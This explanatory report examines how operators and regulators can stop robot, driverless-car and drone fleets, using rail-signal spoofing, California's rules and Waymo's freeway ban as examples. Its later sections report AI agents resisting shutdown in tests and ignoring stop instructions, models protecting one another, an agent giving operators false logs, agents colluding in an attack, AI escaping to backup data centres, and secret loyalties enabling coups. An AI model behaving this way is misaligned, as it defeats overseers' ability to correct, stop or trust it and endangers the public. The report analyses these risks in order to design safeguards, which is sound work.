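Poland's railways show the danger of a stop channel that anyone can use. Their radio stop system lets any train or post halt all trains within a small radius, according to CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team (The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*). This helps a driver who sees an obstacle on the line and has no time to ask permission. But the system did not check who was sending the signal, and in August 2023 false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions (Radio Poland's *False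 emergency signals stop trains across Poland*, 2023).

Checking signatures would have prevented much of this. But every train and post would have needed a working key, and a driver whose key had expired could not have warned the others.

Robots that reject suspicious orders, like those Zhou and Hunt propose, might reject a genuine stop command. A separate channel also helps with this problem, because the robots could apply their test only to orders to move and obey any properly signed order to stop.

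The channel isn't stop-only in practice if an attacker can undo the stop through another channel. A designer can require someone to restart each machine by hand, but this makes recovery from a false stop slow. If 20 employees each need 10 minutes per machine, restarting 1,000 machines takes them more than eight hours.

### Staged and inspected updates

With staged updates, a company sends new software to a few machines first and checks for problems before sending it to the rest. Suppose 10 machines in a fleet of 1,000 get an update on the first day, 90 more on the second and the other 900 on the fourth. If a bad update causes visible trouble within a day, it harms 10 machines instead of 1,000. Staging works less well against an attacker, who can write the software to behave normally until every machine has it.

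Inspecting updates can catch some problems that waiting to install them would miss. Ruter is introducing a way to delay messages to its Yutong buses so that it can examine updates before they arrive. Britain avoids remote updates for its Yutong buses and installs new software in workshops instead, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), which puts the number of these buses in England at about 600. Singapore also requires authorised staff to update its public buses on site, over a cable.

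All of these also delay urgent repairs. In the staged example, 900 machines would wait three days for a fix to a flaw that attackers might already be using. A workshop that could update 20 buses a day would need 30 days for 600. Companies will want a faster route for emergencies, but attackers would want to use it too, so it should at least require two people.

Yarbo had the opposite problem with its garden robots. It distributed the fix over the internet, so owners who had sensibly taken their robots offline had to reconnect them to get it. Server repairs don't depend on owners reconnecting their robots. Unitree fixed the server part of Laflamme's second flaw within about two months, but the faults in the robots' own software were harder to fix and took longer.

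The component that enforces the stop arguably shouldn't accept remote updates. Otherwise a hijacker could send an update that removes the timer, and the machine would keep operating after its permission expired. But without remote updates, a mistake in that component stays there until a technician visits. At half an hour per machine, fixing 1,000 machines would take 500 hours, so the component should be simple enough to test thoroughly beforehand.

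### A switch on each machine

A physical switch can stop a machine even if a hijacker controls its software, its radio and the central server, but only if the switch cuts power to the motors directly or triggers a separate controller that brakes first and then cuts power. A button that only sends a stop request to the main software is a much weaker safeguard. Makris said that after someone pressed the emergency stop on a Yarbo robot, a hacker could send a command that turned the robot back on.

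The main drawback of switching machines off by hand is the time it takes, because someone has to go to each one. If 50 employees could each reach and switch off one car every 10 minutes, they would need more than three hours to switch off 1,000 cars. Nobody can reach a switch on a drone in flight, and approaching a hijacked mower to press its button is dangerous.

Bystanders may be the only people close enough to act in time, so the stop switch should be easy to find and work without a key. Some people will then stop delivery robots for fun. Requiring a key to restart the machine would prevent a hijacker from undoing the stop remotely, but it would make each prank more expensive for the operator.

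## Who can order a whole fleet to stop, and how fast it obeys

Switching off 1,000 machines by hand takes hours, so anyone who wants to stop a whole fleet quickly has to go through its operator. Somebody has to notice the problem, and somebody with the authority to stop the fleet has to decide to do so. The operator then has to learn of the decision, send the command and confirm that the machines stopped.

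People usually account for most of the delay. Suppose a firefighter sees a driverless taxi heading for a fire hose. (The figures here and in the worked examples below are illustrative.) The firefighter takes 15 seconds to find and dial the company's number, waits 30 seconds for an answer and spends 40 seconds explaining which car it is. The company's assistant takes 5 seconds to send a stop command, the network delivers it in half a second, and the car brakes in 3 seconds. In total, this takes about a minute and a half. Doubling the network's speed would save only a quarter of a second, while a large ID number painted on the car might save 20 seconds of explanation.

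| Step | Warehouse with a central planner | Driverless taxis | Swarm with no control station | Drones with many owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Planner detects a robot off its route | Staff, police or passengers see it | Bystanders may see it first | Each owner watches one drone |
| Decide to stop | Site manager | Company, police or regulator | Whoever launched it | Regulator or each owner |
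| Reach the operator | Same building | Phone call or message | Nobody may be listening | One owner at a time |
| Send the command | Planner stops clearing moves | Mobile-phone network | Radio from nearby, if anyone has the keys | Each owner's remote control |
| Confirm the result | Robots report their positions | Cars report their positions | Watch the sky | Nobody has a full list |

Driverless taxis make their own driving decisions, but one company stays in contact with every car, so stopping them is much more like stopping the warehouse robots than the swarm.

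### California's rules for driverless cars

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies with driverless cars on its public roads to staff an emergency phone line and answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. This limit should prevent a repeat of the long hold times during San Francisco's blackout.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires whoever answers an emergency responder's call to know what the car is doing and be able to immobilise it, let the responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so that a responder standing beside it can reach the company's staff within 30 seconds.

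Responders can also clear an area of driverless cars by sending the company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies the place by address, intersection or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that place. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), the text of the underlying law, allows dispatchers, police officers and other first responders to send these messages. They decide how long the area stays closed and can extend the time.

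When officials tell a company that they want to start using the system, the company has 30 business days to give them the information they need. A town that waits until a wildfire to sign up could therefore be too late.

The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars. If a dispatcher takes a minute to write the message, the company uses its full two minutes, and a car then has to drive 400 metres at 5 metres per second to get out, the area is clear after 4 minutes and 20 seconds at best. Traffic or a blocked road could add much more time. The California DMV press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company may lose permissions if its cars stay in a closed area. But the deployment rules set no deadline for the last car to leave and don't require the company to confirm that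 the area is empty.

Some commenters objected that an earlier draft required more than the law did. The California DMV agreed and changed its definition of a closed area to match the law, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The law exempts driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds or more from the voice link, but their operators must still have the phone line and obey geofencing messages.

### What the regulator can order

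The department can restrict a company without suspending its whole permit. It can limit the fleet's size, the cars' speed, and where, when and in what weather they drive, or it can require a person in each car. To suspend a permit, it normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but if it finds an "imminent hazard", it can act immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

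The department also has to hear about problems in time to act. Police can now write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has to send it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority.

A deployment permit has no expiry date. It remains valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so if the regulator is slow to act, the cars keep driving. Testing permits expire after two years, which is far too long to help in an emergency, but the company then has to ask for permission again.

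### How Waymo's cars left the freeways

The department used its emergency power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

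This was the second such halt of the year. The dates below come from Sataua; Dent's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026); Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026); Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026); and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

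| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents |
| June | It recalled over 3,800 cars that might enter closed freeways |
| Late July | It began to bring freeway rides back |
| 1 October to 6 November | Its cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | They had three more |
| 11 November | California barred them from freeways |
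| 17 November | The state announced the ban, and Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving elsewhere too |
| 19 November | Waymo filed two recalls |

Eleven incidents happened in the six weeks before the order. Removing freeways from the cars' routes probably took a tiny fraction of that time, so a faster stop command would have made little difference. Quicker reporting and an earlier decision might have prevented several of the incidents.

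The regulator's authority was also limited to California, so its order did not cover Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where Waymo had offered freeway rides too, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the wider pause came days after the order. Cars with the same weakness therefore seem to have kept using freeways in other states after California had called this an imminent hazard.

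### One order for one shared fault

Waymo could take all its cars off the freeways with one decision because it controls every car's software and permitted routes. The cars drive themselves, so a company can have central authority over a fleet without driving the cars remotely.

But Waymo also had to make a decision for the whole fleet because all its cars had the same fault. Rivers reports that each recall appears to cover all 4,488 of them. When one human driver enters a construction closure, the police have no reason to take other drivers off the road.

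Central authority has been less useful for getting the cars safely back on the freeways. A company can stop its fleet without understanding the fault, but it needs to understand the fault before restarting. The fleet stopped in May and began returning in late July, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. A similar failure may have occurred with school buses. According to Claims Journal, federal investigators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses, since most of the violations came after the update.

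The scope of a stop matters too. Waymo's cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The company says they have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. If so, halting the entire fleet could put many passengers into more dangerous cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that these figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. They also cover all driving, so they are weak evidence of how safely the cars handle construction closures. Given this evidence, banning the cars only from freeways seems sensible.

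California could apparently go further, because its rules let it immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Waymo was still working on the freeway remedy in late November, and for now it keeps the cars off freeways.

### How many machines one person can supervise

The number of machines per person varies widely, partly because the people have different jobs. A Zipline pilot may oversee up to six delivery drones. Waymo had about 43 cars per assistant in February 2026, but assistants don't have to watch cars that haven't asked for help.

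Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle, which they call the fan-out, with

N = t / s + 1

where t is how long a machine can work alone and s is how long a person needs to attend to it. If a drone works alone for 10 minutes and then needs a minute of attention, one person can handle 11 of them. Better onboard autonomy raises t, and with it the number of machines per person. In field exercises that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2021, single operators directed more than 100 drones and ground robots, mostly by giving tasks to groups of them.

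The formula doesn't predict how quickly a supervisor would notice a machine that misbehaves without signalling for help. If a supervisor checks each machine in turn for five seconds, a fault goes unseen on average for about 15 seconds with six drones, nearly two minutes with 43 machines, and more than four minutes with 100. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers over 6 kilometres in that time.

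Automatic alarms can help, but they are hard to trust when real faults are rare. Suppose each of 43 cars has a serious fault once in 1,000 hours and a false alarm once in 10 hours. The supervisor gets about four false alarms an hour and a real one roughly once a day. After 100 false alarms, many people would respond slowly to the next alarm.

In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, a German Aerospace Center paper, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) point out that people struggle to stay alert when they only watch. People also perform worse when their workload suddenly jumps, as it does in an emergency stop. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich suggest giving supervisors a more active part in the work.

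They also distinguish supervisors who watch constantly, those who review the machines' actions from time to time, and those who set limits before a mission. Someone who reviews a flight afterwards can only improve the next one, so stopping a fault in progress takes either constant watching or a limit set in advance. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich think constant supervision doesn't suit decentralised swarms, because an operator can hardly follow so many local interactions in real time. Limits set beforehand, such as a maximum flight time, still work.

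Their overall case for central control is less convincing. They conclude that central control with backups does better on every measure, but their own comparison rates it below decentralised and hybrid designs for fault tolerance and reliable communication. The ratings summarise trends in other studies. The paper did not test how fast operators stop a swarm, but it gives good reasons to expect them to be slow.

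Vásárhelyi points out that swarm operators treat the drones as interchangeable, so an operator may also find it easier to stop a whole swarm than one faulty drone in it. Shrinking the swarm's permitted area might bring the whole group back, but a faulty drone might ignore the new boundary. The operator would then need a way to single it out.

### Fleets with many owners or nobody in charge

A thousand drones owned by a thousand different people have no common operator. A regulator can ban them all from flying, but each owner has to hear about the ban and obey it. If half of the remaining unaware owners learn of it each hour, about 16 are still unaware after six hours. Many small drones have less than an hour of battery, so flights already in the air may end sooner than that, and the ban mainly has to prevent new take-offs.

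Because the owners are independent, one owner's mistake affects only one drone, and a mistaken order to one owner grounds only that drone. But drones with the same software can still share a fault, and no single owner can stop them all.

The manufacturer may be able to fill this gap. California already forbids manufacturers to let a privately owned driverless car drive itself on public roads if it lacks an available update that its manufacturer has tested and released. The manufacturer therefore decides whether the car's automated driving works. Buyers must also be told that they can use the feature only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit. A company with this power could stop thousands of private cars almost as easily as Waymo can stop its own.

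Drone makers can also give up such power. In January 2025, DJI stopped blocking take-offs in most restricted zones in the United States and began warning pilots instead. The pilot now decides, and may have a good reason to fly there, such as helping firefighters. But the change also removes a quick way to ground many drones.

Police who want to stop one private drone usually have to find its pilot. US rules require most registered drones to broadcast their identity and the location of the pilot or the take-off point, so an officer with a suitable receiver knows where to go. If that location is 500 metres away, an officer walking at 1.5 metres per second still needs more than five minutes to reach it.

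A swarm without a control station can be harder still to stop. If the people who launched it have left, there may be nobody to contact. Police could broadcast a stop command only if they had a compatible radio and the right key, and few police forces would have either. Unless someone set a limit before launch, police might have to wait for the batteries to run out.

### Stopping a machine on the spot

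People next to a machine need a way to stop it even when its operator answers quickly. A car at 15 metres per second travels 450 metres in the 30 seconds that California allows for answering a call. The caller may also describe the wrong car, or the car may have lost its connection. Someone at the scene can often see a person trapped under a wheel before anyone in a control room does.

California's rule on manual override systems applies only to cars that have them, although the state's press release lists access to such systems among its requirements. Police and firefighters must be able to use the override to immobilise or move the car, and the company must train them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) includes ordinary controls among these systems, such as an accessible way to switch off the automated driving, and a brake, accelerator or steering wheel that lets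 the car's operator take over. A car built without a steering wheel and pedals may have no such override, so responders would depend on the company's staff to move it.

Passengers have less control. Someone in the back of a driverless taxi can't easily reach the brake, and a button that asks the car to pull over relies on the driving software. Pulling over is usually what a passenger wants, because a sudden stop in a fast lane could be worse than another minute in the car. But if the driving software is the problem, the passenger needs a button that bypasses it.

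Bystanders can often stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, because its collision avoidance works without a phone call or a radio link. In November, Highway Patrol officers similarly used a vehicle to block the Waymo when it moved onto the shoulder to get past. Standing in front of a car is a dangerous method to rely on because it fails when the car doesn't detect the person, and pranksters can use it too.

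Hand signals are safer, but driverless cars don't always interpret them correctly. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall. A cautious design would keep a stop signal in force until someone cancels it, even if the car can no longer see the person who gave it. But a car could then remain at a junction long after the officer has left, so it should request help if nobody waves it on.

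In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan adds that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer. A camera can't verify a hand signal the way a computer verifies a digital signature. A car could sensibly stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, but it should be much more careful about obeying someone who waves it forward.

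## Stopping a fleet when the AI running it is the problem

People may need to stop the AI model that runs a fleet, for example because its training left it with a goal that nobody intended. Operators have had to stop fleets because of faults, overloads and hijackers, but there is no well-known case of an operator shutting down a large robot fleet for this reason. The argument is therefore based mostly on how fleets work, with some evidence from software agents and older weapons.

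AI agents have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found this in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, and Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports it in a model controlling a robot dog. Researchers disagree about the cause. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour in one test to unclear instructions, and the behaviour stopped once the instructions gave shutdown priority. In Palisade's simulated robot trials, explicit instructions made it rarer but did not eliminate it. An operator needs a way to stop the fleet that works whether or not unclear instructions are the cause.

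### Asking the AI to stop

The quickest method is to tell the AI to stop its machines, and a cooperative AI could also park them safely. But this works only if the AI obeys. Early in 2026, an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to keep such agents well behaved. It ignored her repeated instructions to stop, and she had to cut it off (Fortune, 2026).

Designers can train an AI to accept shutdown, but they can't easily guarantee that it will. Suppose a delivery AI scores 10 points for each parcel and loses 1,000 for ignoring a stop command. (The figures in this example and the worked examples below are illustrative.) If ignoring the command lets it deliver 101 more parcels, it gains 10 points overall. A larger penalty only raises the number of extra parcels it needs to offset the loss.

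Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that, on an ordinary scale of scores, the penalty for ignoring a stop command would have to be infinitely larger than any reward to ensure that the AI obeys. The designer therefore has to rank obeying the command above every other goal. Even then, the surrounding equipment has to be able to reach a safe state. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, concludes that a reliable stop needs outside layers that work without the AI's cooperation.

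### Switching off an AI in a data centre

Once someone switches off the servers of a centralised fleet, the AI makes no more decisions for its robots. The robots finish the movements already in their memory and then stop if their permissions expire. Otherwise, they follow their lost-link behaviour.

| What people switch off | What the robots do | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's servers at one site | Stop when their permissions expire | A backup site takes over |
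| The site's electricity | Nothing at first | Backup power keeps the servers running |
| The site's network | Lose contact | A connection that people missed |
| The issuer of permissions | Stop when their permissions expire | Another issuer with a valid key |

Backup sites are the most obvious difficulty. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If people have a 90% chance of switching off each site in time, their chance of switching off every site is 73% with three sites and 35% with ten.

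Officials may also struggle to find the sites where the AI is running. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can run at smaller and less visible sites. They conclude that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped control. Even if officials did cut it, backup power might keep the servers running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection.

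Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps. Before that, people can monitor the AI, revoke its credentials, have the developer shut down the model, have the data centre's operator shut down the building, or force network companies to disconnect it. These steps may not fail independently, because a capable AI could deceive or pressure the people responsible for several of them. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can restart elsewhere before people detect the problem and carry out the order. For example, if detection takes 20 minutes and a court order takes a day, an AI that needs an hour to restart could do so well before the power is cut.

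If robots need permissions that expire, the fleet is easier to stop than the AI running it. An AI that restarts in another data centre can use the robots again only if they still have permission to operate. People can therefore stop the robots without finding every copy of the AI, as long as they can switch off the issuer of the permissions. The AI might still do harm through the internet.

None of this works on machines that keep operating when they lose contact, such as drones designed to finish their missions despite jamming. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a worse possibility, a "fail-deadly" weapon that may choose and attack new targets once it loses contact. Switching off the central AI in a fleet of such weapons would leave each one to make its own decisions.

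### Who must issue the permissions

If the AI issues its own robots' permissions, it can keep renewing them for as long as it runs. Giving the job to a second AI is also risky, because the two may share a fault. Fortune (2026) reported in April that University of California researchers had found that AI models sometimes acted to preserve one another. That research did not involve robot permissions, but it is a reason to prefer a simpler issuer than a second AI.

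A person can't approve a renewal every five seconds, but could approve an hour of operation at a time. A small computer with no AI on it would then send the five-second renewals until the hour ended or somebody switched it off. With the five-second permissions and city-speed cars from the earlier example, the fleet would stop about 8 seconds after the last renewal. If nobody could reach the computer, the fleet would stop when the approved hour ran out. Requiring hourly approval would cause more unwanted stops. If staff forgot one approval in 10,000, the whole fleet would halt by mistake about once every 14 months.

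The AI must not be able to control the issuer, copy its secret key, or change each machine's timer or the circuit that lets the timer stop the motors. The AI could also use its robots to restart the issuer or keep people away from it, so the issuer should be in a building the robots can't enter.

Staff also need information that doesn't come from the AI. In a scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, an AI agent gives its operator false logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Staff who relied on such logs would keep approving each hour. Inspecting robots in person helps if the deception is widespread. If the AI misreports what 5% of its robots are doing, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it misreports only one robot in 1,000, the same check has about a 6% chance of finding it.

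If the AI took over the issuer, people near the robots could jam the renewals. Jamming would also disrupt other radio users, but every robot in range with a working timer would stop when its timer ran out.

Engineers have proposed expiring permissions for the AI's own processors too. Perez cites designs for chips that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing a licence. Letting the licences lapse could stop the AI even at backup sites nobody had found, but only if those sites used the new chips. No law Perez surveyed covers the chips, servers or electricity a running AI depends on.

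Governments disagree about whether to require emergency shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. If a law covers only the model, a shutdown would end the AI's decisions, but its robots would still need their own way to stop.

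In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji recommend finding the least disruptive action that would end an incident, then finding out who can carry it out. For a robot fleet, that action will often be letting the permissions expire, because shutting down a data centre could also cut off hospitals and other customers.

### When every machine holds a copy

If each robot runs its own copy of the AI, switching off a data centre does little to stop the fleet, so people have to stop every machine. In the earlier example, about ten of 1,000 machines missed a broadcast stop command. Normally, staff could collect those ten. But if robots can install software on one another, a single robot still running could reinstall the AI on machines that people had wiped. A stopped robot should therefore refuse software from other robots and restart only when a person releases it by hand.

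Expiring permissions also work here, as long as the timer is separate from the computer that runs the AI. The fleet still has a central point, which permits the robots to operate but doesn't steer them.

Identical copies may also go wrong together if a fault has a shared trigger, such as a date or a message to the whole fleet. A fault with a local trigger, such as an unusual road sign, affects robots one at a time, so people can learn from the first case. Scharre gives an example from ordinary software. When eight F-22 fighter jets first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the fault, and flying more aircraft on the near side of the line would not have revealed it either.

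Some evidence also comes from AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart. They made contact with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Perez. The other 500 or so did not, so similar agents don't always act alike. The agents' messages may have mattered more than any flaw they shared, but either cause would be a problem for a fleet.

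### What still limits an onboard AI

Robots have physical limits that software in a data centre doesn't have. What follows is reasoning, not the result of a trial.

A robot's onboard model has to be smaller than one in a data centre because the robot's computer runs on a battery. If a robot carries 2 kilowatt-hours, its motors use 300 watts on average and its computer uses 200, it can work for four hours. A data-centre server that draws 10 kilowatts would empty the same battery in 12 minutes. The smaller model will probably be worse at long-range planning and at deceiving people, although better chips will narrow the gap. This limit does not apply if the robot can consult a larger model by radio.

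Charging is a stronger limit. If people cut the power to every charger, all the working robots stop within four hours. But a robot that stands still and uses only 20 watts could last 100 hours, and one that finds an ordinary socket could last indefinitely.

Wear takes much longer to stop a fleet. If 2% of the working robots break down each week and nobody repairs them, about 35% are still working after a year. That is too slow for an emergency, but a fleet still can't run for long without people unless robots also do the repairs. An operator who wants to keep these limits should be careful about letting the same AI run the robots, their chargers and the factory that makes their spare parts.

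### Many identical weapons failing together

In 2016, Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it can do before people correct it. That damage depends on the weapon's ammunition, range and rate of attack, and on how long people take to intervene. Because identical weapons share software flaws, a military has to add up the damage that all of them could do at once.

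A rough formula for his argument is

wrongful attacks = N × min(m, r × t)

where N is the number of weapons with the fault, m is the number of attacks each has ammunition for, r is how many it makes per minute and t is how many minutes people need to stop it. Take 1,000 drones that each carry four missiles and attack once every two minutes. If people stop them after one minute, the drones make about 500 wrongful attacks. After five minutes they have made 2,500, and after eight they have run out of missiles.

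If a person has to approve each attack, operators can stop approving attacks as soon as they notice a fault in the AI. Operators make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same one.

Scharre's main evidence is the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, a person approved the attack after the system misidentified a British jet as a missile. In the second, the crew made the system ready without realising that it would then fire automatically. People did not prevent either error, but they regained control before there were more. Scharre's claim that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft is plausible, but it is a judgement about something that did not happen.

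The Patriot case also weakens his point about human diversity. Army investigators criticised its crews for "trusting the system without question". If thousands of operators have learned to approve whatever the software recommends, they may well make the same mistake.

Testing can't fully remove the risk, because a rare error becomes likely with enough opportunities. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft, and one million encounters at that rate would produce about 100 attacks.

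By contrast, CNA, a US research organisation, drew on recent American operations to argue in 2018 that international talks should focus less on the form of human control and more on reducing mistaken attacks through a wider set of safeguards. This is a fair point, since a person who approves every attack may add little safety if they have poor information. But designers have to anticipate a fault to guard against it before launch. A military also needs human control because, as Scharre warns, some faults will be ones that nobody anticipated.

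Scharre also stresses physical access. When he wrote, militaries used supervised autonomous weapons on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where people could disable them by hand. A remote operator has to rely on software, and the fault or attack that makes a shutdown necessary might also disable that software.

### A few people who command many robots

A fleet that obeys its operators perfectly can also be dangerous if the operators misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. People who plan a coup normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or warn others. Leaders who replaced these soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leaders would no longer need their cooperation.

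Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.6%. If three people with a robot army can carry out the same coup, that chance rises to 86%.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that a developer could build military robots with secret loyalties, which would pass every security test and later obey the developer instead of the government. Their third concern is that a few officials could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons. These are forecasts, since nobody has carried out such a coup.

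They want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their most capable systems with several groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers would also reduce the risk that Scharre describes, because any one flaw would affect fewer weapons.

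One objection to spreading authority is that it makes an emergency stop slower. Colgan and colleagues describe this problem, as does Perez, though neither was responding to the coup argument. Disconnecting an AI from the internet can mean contacting many private companies, and missing one may leave a connection open. Stopping the activity in one place can also leave it running elsewhere.

Suppose each headquarters has a 90% chance of stopping its robots within ten minutes. If one headquarters commands all 1,000 robots, there is a 10% chance that they are all still moving after ten minutes. If five independent headquarters command 200 each, there is a 41% chance that at least one group is still moving, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five are. On average, 100 robots are still moving either way. Dividing command makes a complete stop less likely but a complete failure much rarer, as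 long as the five headquarters don't use the same AI.

A government can avoid part of this trade-off by having one institution direct the robots and another permit them to operate. A defence ministry could command the force while an office that answers to parliament issued its permissions. A minister who ordered a coup would lose the robots once that office stopped renewing their permissions.

However, someone who controlled the office could help a coup by letting the permissions of loyal units expire. One remedy is to have three institutions issue permissions and let the robots operate while any two agree. No single institution could then disarm the force or keep it running, but an emergency stop would need two of them to act.

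Armed robots also need permissions long enough to outlast enemy jamming. A one-day permission would outlast many jamming attempts, but robots that turned on their own government could keep fighting for up to a day after the last renewal.
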